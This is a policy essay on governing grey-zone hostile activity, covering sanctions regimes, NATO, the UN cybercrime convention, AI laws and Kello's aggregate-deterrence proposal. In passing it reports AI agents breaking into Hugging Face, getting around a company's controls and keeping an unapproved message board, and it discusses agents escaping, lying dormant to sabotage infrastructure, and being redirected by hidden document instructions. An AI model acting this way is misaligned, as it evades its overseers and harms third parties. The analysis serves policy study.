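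The EU's cyber sanctions list is short. It held 19 individuals and seven entities before July, according to Digital Watch's *Council of the EU extends cyber sanctions framework until 2027*. *Cyber-Attacks Regime* (2026), from Malta's Sanctions Monitoring Board, counts eight people among July's additions, so the EU presumably listed the ninth person under other powers. That would bring the total to 27 people and 11 entities in seven years. Many of them probably lost little, since Russian intelligence officers are unlikely to keep savings in European banks.

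In October 2024 the EU created a second sanctions regime for Russia's "hybrid" activities. It applies to those involved in Russian government actions or policies that undermine the EU's values or its members' security, stability, independence and integrity, according to EEAS's *Russian hybrid threats*. It does not require a computer break-in or a particular amount of damage, so it can cover someone who only spreads propaganda. The Brussels Times' *EU extends sanctions for Russia-linked hybrid threats to 2027* (2026) reports that it covered 80 individuals and 20 entities by October 2026. The Council has extended it to 9 October 2027, according to the Council of the EU's *Russia’s hybrid activities* (2026).

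This second regime is the closest thing in Europe to a governance category for the grey zone. It has a trigger, a permitted response and a body that applies it, and in two years it has been used against far more people than the cyber regime has in seven. But the trigger depends on which country is responsible. The Iranian operators who invented seven journalists would fall outside both regimes, because they didn't break into any systems and weren't working for Russia. The EU sanctions Iran on other grounds. The hybrid regime is also wider than unpeace because it can cover people involved in violent sabotage.

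### NATO below Article 5

Article 4 of NATO's founding treaty commits the allies to consult whenever any of them believes a member's territory, political independence or security is under threat. An ally doesn't need to prove who is responsible, and the treaty sets no minimum level of harm. Poland and Estonia requested consultations in September 2025, after Russian drones entered Polish airspace and Russian fighter jets entered Estonian airspace. An ally could also request consultations over a failed payment system.

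NATO can also send specialists. It sent its first counter-hybrid support team to Montenegro in 2019, and in 2023 it launched a scheme for allies to help one another with serious cyber incidents. Such help would be more useful than a statement during the four days without card payments, because specialists might get the system working sooner.

NATO consultation often ends in a statement. After the EU and Britain accused Russia in July 2026, the North Atlantic Council, NATO's main decision-making body, called on Russia to stop "these destabilizing activities", according to The Kyiv Independent's *EU imposes sanctions against Russian cyber war complex*. NATO has no sanctions of its own, so its members or the EU would have to impose any penalty.

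### The UN cybercrime convention

The UN General Assembly adopted a convention against cybercrime in December 2024. States that join must make it a crime to break into computers, interfere with data or systems, or use computers for theft and fraud. They must also help one another preserve electronic evidence and extradite suspects.

About 70 states signed the UN Convention against Cybercrime in Hanoi in October 2025. The United States did not sign there. The convention will enter into force 90 days after the 40th state ratifies it. Many Western countries and others already cooperate under the Council of Europe's 2001 Budapest Convention, but Russia and China never joined it.

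The new convention suits the Binance theft because it covers purely financial crimes and doesn't require anyone to show that a state was involved. But a government that had ordered the theft would be unlikely to hand over its own hackers, and the convention lets states refuse some requests on grounds such as sovereignty and security. Its offences also require intent, so it is a poor fit for the Hugging Face case, where nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted the agents to attack another company.

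### AI laws and the harm they define

#### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 uses two definitions that matter here. A "serious incident" is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these results:

- a death or serious harm to somebody's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
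- serious harm to property or the environment

Financial loss is not on the list. The payments attack cost businesses €300 million, but it might not count as a serious incident because engineers reversed the disruption and lost sales aren't obviously harm to property.

"Systemic risk" is much wider. It concerns the most capable general-purpose AI models and includes significant effects on the EU's market, public security or "the society as a whole" that can spread at scale. This could cover a banking failure, damage to public institutions and probably many small harms. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations has the capabilities that create such a risk. The model's developer must test it, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office.

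A developer has to guard against broadly defined systemic risks but only has to report serious incidents, which are defined more narrowly. It might therefore have to try to prevent its model from disabling a payment system, yet have no duty to report it if the model did so.

These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers for breaches since August 2026. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. When the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI, it did not propose changing the start date of these duties.

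The EU AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026), a paper for the think tank Carnegie Europe, argues that this exclusion matters a great deal because some of the most important autonomous cyber tools may emerge in those areas. Removing it would do little about foreign attackers, who would not follow the Act anyway, but would have more effect on hacking tools that European governments build for themselves.

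#### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commits a cyberattack or a crime such as theft or extortion without meaningful human oversight; or evades the control of its developer or user.

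The law counts intangible property, so stolen cryptocurrency could pass the financial threshold. The Binance theft was large enough, but people directed it. Most of the cost of the Jaguar Land Rover shutdown was lost production, which might not count as damage to property even if an AI agent had carried out the whole attack alone.

The single-incident requirement also excludes some very large campaigns. If a state's agents did $20,000 of damage to each of 60,000 small firms, the total would be $1.2 billion, but a developer could argue that these were 60,000 incidents, each far below the threshold.

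Large developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risks and must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. The state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation. Losing control of a model counts as such an incident if it causes death or injury, but the Hugging Face break-in caused neither. OpenAI would still have had to report the break-in if its agents deceived the company to get around its controls in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely. It is debatable whether the agents' unapproved message board meets that description.

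SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A smaller model that was just as good at hacking would fall outside it.

#### American access before release

An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" under which AI companies would give the US government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. In principle, officials could then discover that a model could shut down a payment system before anyone used it to do so. The order says it creates no licensing requirement, though in Lawfare's view the government was already licensing models in practice.

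The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether officials look for economic damage, what results would worry them, or what they would then ask a company to do.

### What each instrument covers

| Instrument | Purely economic loss | Harm to institutions | Many small incidents added together | A foreign state | A private developer |
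|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN norms | If critical infrastructure stops working | If critical infrastructure stops working | No rule for adding them | Yes, but voluntary | No |
| EU cyber sanctions | Yes, if significant | Yes, if someone attacks their computers | Unclear; the test refers to the effect of an attack | Its officers and agencies | Possibly, if it is outside the EU and responsible for an attack |
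| EU hybrid sanctions | Yes, if it destabilises | Yes | Yes, as part of Russian policy | Russian officials and bodies only | Only if it supports Russian activity |
| NATO consultation | Yes, if an ally sees a threat | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition | Yes | No |
| UN cybercrime convention, once in force | Yes | If the act is a listed crime | As separate crimes | No; it deals with people and companies | Yes, for intentional crimes |
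| EU AI Act | Under "systemic risk"; doubtful as a "serious incident" | Under "systemic risk" | Probably, under "systemic risk" | No | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | Property loss above $1 billion | No | No; one incident must pass the threshold | No | Yes |
| US access before release | Not public | Not public | Not public | No | Yes, voluntarily |

Most kinds of harm appear somewhere in the table, including purely economic loss, but the institutions and rules that cover them are poorly connected. If a foreign intelligence service used an American company's model to stop a European country's card payments, the EU could sanction the intelligence officers, and the AI Office could investigate whether the developer had managed the risk. These are separate procedures that need different evidence, and no single body is responsible for the whole case.

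The EU and NATO may never recognise that small incidents form a pattern. NIS2, an EU cybersecurity directive, requires many medium-sized and large organisations in important sectors to report significant incidents. It exempts most small firms, which an attacker would choose if it wanted to spread the damage thinly.

Existing rules also cover cross-border accidents poorly. If a company's AI agents escape and do $500 million of damage abroad, sanctions and the cybercrime convention are unlikely to apply, and the damage is below California's threshold. The AI Act might apply if the developer offered the model in Europe, but any fine would go to public budgets rather than to the businesses that lost money.

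Csernatoni and Pawlak found a different gap in July 2026. They think Europe has plenty of rules but wrote them for human operators and for software that behaves the same way each time. A regulator can test such software before it goes on sale, but an AI agent may behave differently once it has new tools or reads a document containing hidden instructions. It can also do harm using access its owner gave it. Csernatoni and Pawlak want organisations that use agents to limit their access, record their actions and be able to suspend them.

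One of their examples is a fault in Microsoft's Copilot assistant, which the company confirmed in February 2026. For weeks, the assistant had summarised confidential emails even though customers' settings should have prevented it. No intruder was involved, so a security system designed to detect only outsiders would have missed the fault.

Csernatoni and Pawlak's criticism of the AI Act is a little too broad. Organisations that use high-risk systems do have duties under the Act, such as monitoring the systems and keeping their logs. An AI system that helps keep an electricity grid safe would normally be high-risk, so the company operating it would have such duties once those rules applied. But an office assistant or a programming agent usually isn't high-risk, and the Binance hackers used an internal AI tool to get into developers' systems. The gap that Csernatoni and Pawlak describe therefore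 exists mainly in ordinary workplaces.

They also point out that attackers need services from other companies, such as model access, cloud computing and payment systems. Europe lacks clear rules about who may buy the riskier services and what legal authority a government has to cut off a hostile customer. The sanctions on Media Land show one way to do this. But sanctions need the agreement of 27 governments, and an attacker's agents could finish their work and move to another host before the ministers met.

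European defenders also depend on outside suppliers, many of them American. A European hospital that used one of the Anthropic models withdrawn in June to look for intruders in its network would have lost access to it until July.

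## Would punishing whole campaigns deter them?

Kello proposes that victims of unpeace change their doctrine now, because a new treaty might never come. By doctrine he means the working assumptions officials use to decide when and how to respond. Under his proposal, which he calls punctuated deterrence, a government would add up the harm from a series of hostile acts, then choose its own moment to impose one heavy penalty, or a few, for all of them. Kello describes this as an attempt "to punish backwards". It works only if the rival expects the penalty to outweigh the benefits of the attacks. No government has openly adopted the idea, so the evidence on whether it would work is indirect.

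### Kello's four principles

Kello's first principle is that victims should punish campaigns rather than single acts. Suppose a rival's hackers disrupt a tax office in March, leak a minister's emails in June and shut down a port's booking system in September. Officials who judge each act separately may never do more than protest. Under Kello's approach, they could answer all three in November, so the rival could not assume in April that it had got away with the first. CEPA, a think tank that studies European security, made a similar complaint in late 2025, finding that Europe had no clear thresholds and still treated most sabotage, cyber interference and misinformation as isolated crimes.

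Kello also wants governments to protect the country's information as well as its territory and machines, a principle he calls "virtual integrity". The minister's leaked emails would count towards the total even though no equipment broke. But a democratic government that tries to protect public debate may end up restricting it. He admits this problem and prefers to penalise the foreign state in some other area. Officials would still have to decide how much a leak adds to the total.

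Kello's third principle, issue linkage, is to penalise a rival in another area. If the victim only hacks back, the rival can keep fighting where it is strong and avoid penalties where it is weak. The victim might therefore respond to a leak with sanctions on a whole industry. Kello's 2022 book seems to give cyber operations a larger role. According to Rosenfield, it proposes "cumulative, targeted, and decisive cyber operations" by a coalition of willing NATO members.

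The last principle is to make threats clearly and carry them out. If a government says only that it might retaliate, its rival may doubt that it will. Kello considers it even more damaging to announce a punishment and not carry it out.

A victim that sets its own threshold of total harm will find it harder to make that threshold clear. Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote about nuclear strategy, pointed out that a known line encourages attacks right up to it, while a cautious opponent may keep well back from an uncertain one. Kello thinks Western governments are too vague about unpeace, so rivals assume the line is far away, and too precise about war, so rivals know which acts are safe.

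### How a rival might respond to a threshold

An example with invented numbers shows how much deterrence depends on whether the rival believes the threat. Suppose each operation costs the victim €50 million and is worth a net €10 million to the rival, which can run up to 20 operations a year. Once the year's harm reaches a threshold, the victim imposes a single penalty that costs the rival €300 million.

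| What the rival believes | Operations it runs | Harm to the victim |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold is €500 million and the penalty is certain | 9 | €450 million |
| The threshold is €500 million and the penalty has an even chance of happening | 9 | €450 million |
| The threshold is secret and the penalty is certain | 0 | None |
| The threshold is secret and the penalty has an even chance of happening | 20 | €1 billion |

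With a known threshold, the rival stops at nine operations and gains €90 million, because a tenth would trigger the penalty. Even if the rival thinks the victim is only 50% likely to impose it, running all 20 operations would gain €200 million against an expected penalty of €150 million. The net gain of €50 million is less than the rival gets by stopping at nine.

Suppose the victim keeps its threshold secret, and the rival thinks it is equally likely to be any number of operations from one to 20. Each operation then adds a 5 per cent chance of a €300 million penalty. That is an expected cost of €15 million for a gain of €10 million, so the rival runs none. But if the rival thinks there is only an even chance that the victim will punish anyone, the expected cost per operation falls to €7.5 million, and the rival runs all 20.

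A secret threshold is therefore better for a victim with a reputation for punishing, but much worse for one without. By Kello's own account, Western governments lack that reputation, so they would probably do better with a published threshold, though they would then have to tolerate a good deal of harm below it. They could publish a lower threshold, but a rival might not believe that anyone would impose a €300 million penalty for €100 million of damage.

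*Assessing Irresponsibility in Cyber Operations* (2025), a study from the European technology think tank Interface, avoids this calculation by setting limits on kinds of conduct. It lists seven "red flags" that should prompt a firm response, whether they arise from one operation or a linked campaign. These include causing injury, interfering in political processes, preparing to disrupt civilian services and losing control of an operation. A rival can't stay within these limits just by doing slightly less damage each time. But financial loss alone is not a red flag, so a state could steal billions without clearly triggering one.

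### Two attacks and the American response

Kello's evidence that punishment has been too weak includes two well-known attacks on American targets. In November 2014, hackers wiped much of the computer network at Sony Pictures and published employees' emails and unreleased films. They wanted the studio to withdraw *The Interview*, a comedy about assassinating North Korea's leader, and they threatened violence against cinemas that showed it. (Kello's stricter definition excludes threats of violence, so one of his favourite examples may not be unpeace at all.)

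The FBI blamed North Korea in December, and President Obama promised a proportional response. In January 2015 the United States imposed sanctions on three organisations and ten individuals, though North Korea was already under heavy sanctions. North Korea's internet connection had failed for several hours in December, but Washington never claimed responsibility. Kello argues that secret punishment would in any case be a poor warning to other governments.

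In 2016 Russian military hackers stole emails from the Democratic National Committee and Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman, which appeared on WikiLeaks and other websites before the presidential election. The US government publicly accused Russia in October. It waited until late December, after the vote, to expel 35 Russian officials, close two Russian compounds, and sanction Russia's intelligence agencies and a few officers and companies. Michael McFaul, a former ambassador to Moscow, said that "the punishment did not fit the crime". Four years later, suspected Russian hackers were inside American government departments in the SolarWinds operation.

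Kello mainly blames legal and doctrinal confusion for these responses. The Sony case gives this some support, since James Clapper recalled that lawyers objected to a cyber response. Kello's explanation fits the 2016 case less well. Healey (2024), in *Measuring Policy Effectiveness of Cyber Deterrence and Defensibility*, notes that several White House participants said fear of Russian escalation had deterred them. Ben Rhodes, an Obama adviser, worried about attacks on election systems, and Clapper worried about the electricity grid, which a new doctrine wouldn't make any safer.

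Any country with an active intelligence service also has a reason for restraint. Siebens and Pytlak (2025), in *Beyond Denial*, a Microsoft-funded report for the Stimson Center, observe that states avoid harsh penalties for spying because they don't want to face the same penalties for their own spying. Siebens and Pytlak still favour clearer red lines and lawful punishment, and regard deterrence as mostly a matter of political resolve.

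### Disrupting attackers without punishing them

The United States changed its approach in 2018, but not in the way Kello wanted. C4ISRNET's *Two years in, how has a new strategy changed cyber operations* (2019) describes the new policy, "defend forward", as working on foreign networks to prevent attacks. Its method, persistent engagement, is to challenge adversaries' activities wherever they operate. During the 2018 congressional elections, for example, US Cyber Command cut the internet connection of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran fake social media accounts.

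That operation could succeed without deterring anyone, because propagandists can't post while they are offline. *Deterrence in cyberspace* (The Strategist, 2019) reports that American officials later said their operations had stopped Russia from disrupting the election. Kello objects that such operations make attacks harder but don't penalise the attacker, who can try again.

Supporters of persistent engagement largely accept this description and don't see it as a fault. The National Interest's *Persistent Engagement in Cyberspace Is a Strategic Imperative* defines success as keeping the effects of hostile activity too small to matter strategically, rather than dissuading adversaries from acting. A paper from IDA, a research institute that advises the US Defense Department, goes further and says deterrence belongs in military crises and armed conflict. The Strategist's article calls the choice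 between disruption and deterrence a false one, because an operation that disrupts an attacker can also discourage the next attack.

If Russia kept attacking but achieved less each year, Kello would therefore count that as a failure of deterrence, while Cyber Command could count it as a success. Outsiders would also find it hard to tell whether Russia was achieving less. In 2020 Major General John Morrison, the command's outgoing chief of staff, said it judged its work by outcomes and not metrics, according to HSToday. The outcome he mentioned was whether the command had "enabled the collective defense of the nation", which outsiders could not easily check.

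### Has anything reduced the attacks?

Five years after the Pentagon announced its new approach, Healey looked for a fall in hostile activity and found no sign of one. For example, by early 2024 the Chinese group Volt Typhoon had kept its access to some American infrastructure networks for nearly as long as the policy had existed.

The clearest known reduction was in Chinese intrusions. In September 2015, President Obama and President Xi agreed that neither government would steal commercial secrets to help its own companies. The security company FireEye reported a very large drop, which officials from the National Security Agency and the Justice Department later confirmed. Healey credits diplomacy for much of the drop, but intrusions later returned to normal levels. He concludes that adversaries will resume unless governments keep up the pressure.

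Diplomacy may not have been the only cause. In FireEye's figures, the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. The United States had just charged five Chinese military officers with hacking, and Xi was reorganising his armed forces. American officials were preparing economic sanctions shortly before the two presidents met. Kello could reasonably cite the episode in support of linkage, because Washington was threatening trade penalties over a long campaign of theft. It gives less support to his idea of a concentrated burst of punishment, since the effect didn't last.

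Sanctions and indictments have a poor record against Russia and North Korea. Rosenfield calls the charges against the Chinese officers largely symbolic because the officers will probably never enter an American courtroom, and the same is true of most indicted Russians. Western countries imposed very broad sanctions on Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, yet its hostile activity in Europe increased. RUSI's *Maintaining the UK's Intelligence Edge in the Grey Zone* cites data showing more suspected Russian hybrid incidents by early October 2025 than in all of 2024.

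Those sanctions were a response to the invasion, so they don't directly test Kello's proposal, but they weaken it in practice. A threat of sanctions works only if the target still has something to lose, and a country already under heavy sanctions for a war has less to lose. Linkage should have more force against China, which trades far more with the West, though penalties on that trade would also cost the West more.

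This evidence has no control group, because nobody can observe what Russia would have done in 2018 if Cyber Command had left it alone, or in 2017 if Obama had imposed much harsher sanctions. As a partial solution, Healey suggests comparing attacks by hostile states with cyber incidents in general. If only the general incidents fall, better security is the likely explanation. If only the state attacks fall, deterrence becomes more plausible, although a calmer international situation could have the same effect. If both fall, better security and deterrence may both be working, because Healey doubts that security alone would do much to stop determined states. A fall could also mean that attackers have become better at hiding, but he thinks this matters less for the most damaging campaigns, which are usually visible.

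His comparison depends on counting state attacks correctly, and there are few of them. The main academic database he cites lists 429 from 2000 to 2020, while a leading industry report recorded nearly 5,200 confirmed breaches of all kinds in a single year. If private gangs can do what only states once could, it will also be harder to tell state attacks from private ones.

### Europe's response in 2026

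Germany came fairly close to Kello's method in September, though it was responding to a violent attack, which is not unpeace. In early August, somebody sent drones carrying explosives to Leipzig airport, where one reportedly hit a Ukrainian aircraft without detonating. Germany blamed Russia on 1 September and described the attack as part of a long campaign against Europe, according to RFE/RL's *Germany Says Russia Behind 'Hybrid Attack' At Leipzig Airport*.

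*Germany Accuses The Kremlin* (Urban, 2026) reports that the interior minister blamed Russia for the Leipzig drone attack on the basis of police work, intelligence and the pattern of earlier attacks, which had used identically built drones. Germany then chose penalties of a different kind from the attack. It decided to close Russia's consulate in Bonn and a cultural centre, restrict entry for Russians and seek more EU sanctions (Thomas, 2026, *Germany blames Moscow for Leipzig drone attack, closes consulate and cultural center*). Saboteurs attacked a German electricity substation on the day of the announcement, but they must have planned that beforehand, so it is not evidence of whether the penalties will deter anyone.

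European analysts disagree about what should come next. In November, Chatham House urged governments to start by getting better at identifying the perpetrators and explaining the danger to the public. Kello's approach would need both, since voters are unlikely to accept costly sanctions over attacks they have never heard of. Beznosiuk and Dixon (2026) warn in *Europe needs a new strategy for Russian grey zone aggression* that coordinating a response after each attack is not an effective deterrent. ECFR's *From shield to sword* goes well beyond measures like closing a consulate and calls for Europe to be ready to go on the offensive, including with cyber and physical operations.

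### Blaming the wrong state, and escalation

Late attribution is less of a problem for Kello's method than for a countermeasure, because the victim doesn't have to act while the attack is under way and a longer series of attacks gives investigators more evidence. Speed still has some value because, as Diaz argues, each timely public accusation makes it harder for the attacker to deny the next attack.

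Counting attacks together also compounds errors in attribution. If investigators are 90 per cent sure who carried out each of ten attacks, and their errors are independent, the chance that they are right about all ten is only about 35 per cent. This matters most when the total has only just reached the threshold, because removing one attack would bring it back below. If a country had stopped one operation short of the threshold, a rival that wanted it punished could carry out another and make it look like that country's work.

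The rival may also see a single penalty for a year of attacks as disproportionate, particularly if it denies most of them. To justify the penalty, the victim would have to say which incidents it had counted, and some of the evidence for them would be secret. Healey (2019), in *Rough and Ready Frameworks to Measure Persistent Engagement and Deterrence*, calls those who expect a forceful approach to restrain adversaries "hawks" and those who expect it to provoke more attacks "owls". At the time there was no evidence either way. According to an essay in Lawfare, the relative stability of the first three decades of cyber conflict may not survive a period with more crises, so past restraint is a weak guide.

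States may not use countermeasures as punishment, so a lawful penalty would mostly have to consist of unfriendly acts such as sanctions. Kello thinks that Western governments could go further with limited drawbacks, because they would be breaking only their own strict reading of a disputed law. But Russia could use the same argument. It could add up Western sanctions, foreign money for its opposition and Cyber Command's intrusions, announce that together they had passed a threshold of its own, and punish whomever it chose.

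### What AI agents change

A fixed penalty is much less useful when an attacker can cheaply run many more operations. Suppose AI agents let the rival in the earlier example run 200 operations a year instead of 20, with the same gain from each. It would make €2 billion, so a €300 million penalty would no longer make the attacks unprofitable. The victim could restore the deterrent by imposing another €300 million for every further €500 million of harm. But it would need many penalties to draw on, and many of those available against Russia or North Korea have already been used.

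Agents can also divide the harm into pieces too small for anyone to notice. If the victim detects and correctly attributes only half of the damage, a rival can do €900 million of harm while the official total is €450 million. Patterns may also become less useful for attribution. Identical drones pointed German investigators towards Russia, but two unrelated groups running the same open-weight model might leave similar traces.

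No threat can deter an attack that nobody decided to make. Neither OpenAI nor the agents that broke into Hugging Face were considering any sanctions. A threat could still influence the earlier decision to release agents without reliable controls. Interface's red flag for losing control of an operation would influence that decision for states, because a government that lost control of its agents could expect a response whatever it had intended.

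A victim that uses an aggregate threshold must decide whether such accidents count. If they do, a careful rival will stay further below the threshold in case its agents exceed their instructions, but a careless one may face a penalty for an attack it didn't order. If they don't, governments will be able to claim that their tenth operation was an accident.

Better defences avoid some of these problems because they work without identifying the attacker. Hakmeh (2026), in *Europe faces faster cyberattacks than ever*, accepts that AI has made attacks easier but points out that most still exploit old and familiar weaknesses. Suppose fixing those weaknesses added €5 million to the rival's cost for each operation. Its gain would fall from €10 million to €5 million, less than the €7.5 million expected penalty that failed to deter it when the threshold was secret and the threat doubtful. The rival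 would now run no operations, even though the victim's threat was no more believable than before. But AI agents lower the rival's costs, so the defences would have to improve faster than the agents get cheaper.

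## Would a separate category help?

History supports Kello's doubts about a new treaty. Lawyers have proposed a legal status between war and peace since at least the 1940s, but states have never created one. The current proposals differ mainly in whom they would bind and what they would let a victim do.

### Earlier proposals for a middle status

For centuries most lawyers denied that anything lay between peace and war. Green's *The Law of Armed Conflict* traces this view from Cicero and the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius to a British case of 1902, in which Lord Macnaghten said that the law "knows nothing of an intermediate state". The Transvaal government had seized gold days before the Boer War began, and the insurers had to pay because Britain and the Transvaal were still legally at peace when it was taken.

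States did not always separate war from peace so sharply. In 1884, for example, France blockaded Formosa, now Taiwan, without declaring war on China. Schwarzenberger (1943) questioned a legal system that rested on the distinction between war and peace in *Jus Pacis Ac Belli*. He called the condition in between "status mixtus". In it, a state could use limited force, such as a blockade or an armed reprisal, while the law of peace still governed the rest of the relationship. The UN Charter removed most of this freedom in 1945 by forbidding force whether or not a government calls it war.

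Philip Jessup, an American lawyer who later became a judge at the International Court of Justice, returned to the question in 1954. *Handling cyberspace's state of intermediacy through existing international law* (Giovannelli, 2024) quotes a passage in which Jessup would have accepted hostile conduct that "would not be peaceful and yet would be short of" total war. This would have permitted far more than unpeace covers, since the fighting that had just ended in Korea was also short of total war.

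No treaty took up Jessup's idea. In *Peace and War*, McDougal (1955) replied the following year that peace and war form a continuum with many different legal consequences along it. He agreed with the lawyer Julius Stone that the question "War or No War?" may need different answers for different purposes. An insurer and a military commander, for instance, may need to know whether there is a war for unrelated reasons. The law has largely developed this way. The Charter's rules depend on force, IHL depends on armed conflict, and cybercrime laws depend on unauthorised access. A single middle status would have to replace several of these tests. It would also need clear boundaries, and Vestner's *The Divide between War and Peace* finds no widely accepted definition of either war or peace.

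Giovannelli, an Italian naval officer and legal researcher at CCDCOE, has revived Jessup's idea for cyberspace, where he sees permanent low-intensity warfare. He wants IHL's principle of distinction to apply there even before an armed conflict begins, so that only members of the armed forces would carry out cyber operations beyond intelligence gathering. This would restrict states rather than give them new freedoms. But it would also bring a rule of war into peacetime, and officials might find it easier to treat a rival's uniformed hackers as an enemy force. Giovannelli blames the present disorder on unclear law, such as the lack of a definition of peacetime espionage, rather than on a missing treaty. His argument therefore supports clearer readings of existing law at least as much as a new status.

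Philosophers have addressed the problem through the ethics of limited force. Michael Walzer, a just war theorist, separated war from "measures short of war", such as no-fly zones, pinpoint missile strikes and CIA operations. In *From Jus ad Bellum to Jus ad Vim*, Brunstetter and Braun developed this distinction into "jus ad vim", a set of principles for deciding when to use limited force. They adapted the traditional tests for going to war, such as just cause and last resort, and added a new one, the probability of escalation. Under these principles, more reasons could justify a single missile strike than a war, but a government would have to consider whether the strike might start a war.

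When Brunstetter and Frowe (2016) debated jus ad vim, Brunstetter pointed to American drone killings, which don't fit comfortably under the rules of either policing or war. Frowe considers the new principles redundant because the traditional ones, properly understood, already cover limited force. Other critics fear that easier conditions for small strikes would lead to more of them. Jus ad vim remains an ethical theory with no legal standing, and because it concerns violence, it offers little to a country facing non-violent disruption, such as a halt in card payments.

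*Soft War* (2017), a collection edited by Michael Gross and Tamar Meisels, is closer to Kello's subject. It concerns the ethics of unarmed conflict, including cyberattacks, economic sanctions, propaganda and boycotts. Just war theory had neglected such conflict because it concentrates on killing and injury. An ethics of unarmed conflict would permit some tactics if they were necessary and proportionate, which is more attractive when the alternative is bombing than when it is doing nothing. This debate has also remained among scholars.

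### Four present options

#### A new status or treaty

In *Legal Deterrence by Denial*, the American political scientist Maass (2025) proposes a new offence, "gray zone aggression". He defines it as "the use of unarmed means by a State" against another state's sovereignty, territorial integrity or political independence. He adapts this definition from the statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC), which limits aggression to armed force. Leaders would be criminally liable if the act's character, gravity and scale made it a manifest violation of the UN Charter. The offence would not give the victim state a right to respond with force.

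Maass wants to make a hostile state's operations expensive and unlikely to succeed by prosecuting the people who carry them out and by sharing intelligence and police work across borders, whereas Kello relies on heavy penalties against the state itself. If those people fear arrest, their government has to hire more of them and pay them more. AI makes prosecution less effective. In the Chinese campaign that Anthropic uncovered, Claude did most of the tactical work, so there were fewer people to arrest.

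The definition has problems too. Maass gives sabotage and fomenting insurrection as examples of unarmed aggression, though saboteurs and insurgents often carry weapons. It covers only acts by states, so it excludes gangs and accidents caused by private actors. If the ICC applied its present rules on aggression, it could not try nationals of countries that haven't joined the court unless the UN Security Council referred the case. The United States, Russia and China have not joined, and each can veto a referral.

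Russia has long promoted a different kind of treaty. Its 2011 draft convention on information security listed psychological campaigns to destabilise a society among the main threats to peace, and in 2023 Russia and a few allies presented an updated version at the UN. Western governments suspect that such a treaty would mainly help states censor what their citizens read. Russia's conduct doesn't help its case. Kurosaki notes that Russia promises in its official doctrine to protect its "information sovereignty", while Britain and the United States hold its foreign intelligence service responsible for the SolarWinds hack.

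In 2017 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, proposed a "Digital Geneva Convention". Governments would promise not to attack private companies or critical infrastructure, and to report software flaws to the manufacturers instead of stockpiling them. An independent organisation would investigate attacks and publish evidence about which states were behind them. Governments never negotiated the convention. Technology companies signed a voluntary accord in 2018, but it can't bind state hackers. The investigating body was probably the most useful part of the plan, since a victim can't punish anyone without knowing who attacked.

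#### Agreed thresholds within existing law

Governments could instead agree on what the present rules mean. NATO's members might declare, for example, that a state violates another's sovereignty by stopping a nationwide essential service for more than 24 hours. The victim could then respond in the ways the law already allows. Giovannelli argues that the unclear threshold for force encourages states to operate just below it, but a clear threshold might do the same.

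The better argument for an agreed threshold is that it would help allies act together. Kurosaki points out that when several governments sanction the same hackers, each acts under its own domestic law. Their separate decisions don't amount to a joint finding that the hackers' state broke international law, and allies would need such a finding for any collective response stronger than retorsion.

Kurosaki thinks governments could settle the matter through revised national positions, alliance statements or the UN's Global Mechanism. They would have to overcome wide differences. Austria's 2024 position treats industrial cyber espionage as a breach of sovereignty, while the United States has not accepted that sovereignty is a separate rule in cyberspace. It also opposed giving the Mechanism a working group on international law.

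#### Narrow bans

A ban on one kind of attack requires less agreement about everything else. Brianna Rosen and Jam Kraprayoon of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) argued in Foreign Affairs in April 2026 that AI agents are a "fundamentally new category" of national security threat, according to IAPS's *In Foreign Affairs*. QOSHE's *Cyberwar's New Frontier* (2026), an extract from the article, describes the danger of agents that settle in critical sectors, lie dormant for long periods and then delete enough data to halt large parts of an economy.

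Lara Translate's *Cyberwar's New Frontier*, an automated summary of the article, lists several proposed remedies, such as common crisis-management tools and reporting rules for serious incidents. It also mentions an agreement in which the United States and China would both give up autonomous attacks on critical infrastructure. According to the summary, criminals would never abide by such an agreement.

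The two governments would have trouble defining "autonomous". In the Chinese campaign, a person spent a few minutes approving a break-in after Claude had worked for hours. If such approval counts as human control, a state could comply with the ban by having someone briefly approve each break-in. If it doesn't count, the ban might also cover ordinary malware, which has run without supervision since the Morris worm. Each government would also want to check that the other was complying, but neither is likely to open its secret hacking programmes to inspection. States have "powerful incentives" to develop these agents, as Kraprayoon and a co-author wrote in Just Security, an online law and policy journal.

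So far Washington and Beijing have agreed to much less. Before Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, American officials suggested that AI companies in both countries "police themselves" and share information, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*. After the summit, the two governments announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, as Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*. They use different names for the subject. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes an American statement about "SI incidents" (from "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term) and a Chinese one about "AI incidents", but neither quoted passage defines an incident.

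*Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that the American trade representative confirmed "no specific new AI developments" from the meeting. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the two leaders agreed in November that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but that neither side explained how this would work. An intelligence agency could argue that the agreement doesn't cover breaking into a foreign bank, because that isn't a military decision.

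#### Rules based on harm

A harm-based rule would apply to anyone whose computer systems caused serious loss to others, whether a government, a gang or a company. Investigators would have to establish what happened and who controlled the system, but could leave the motive until later.

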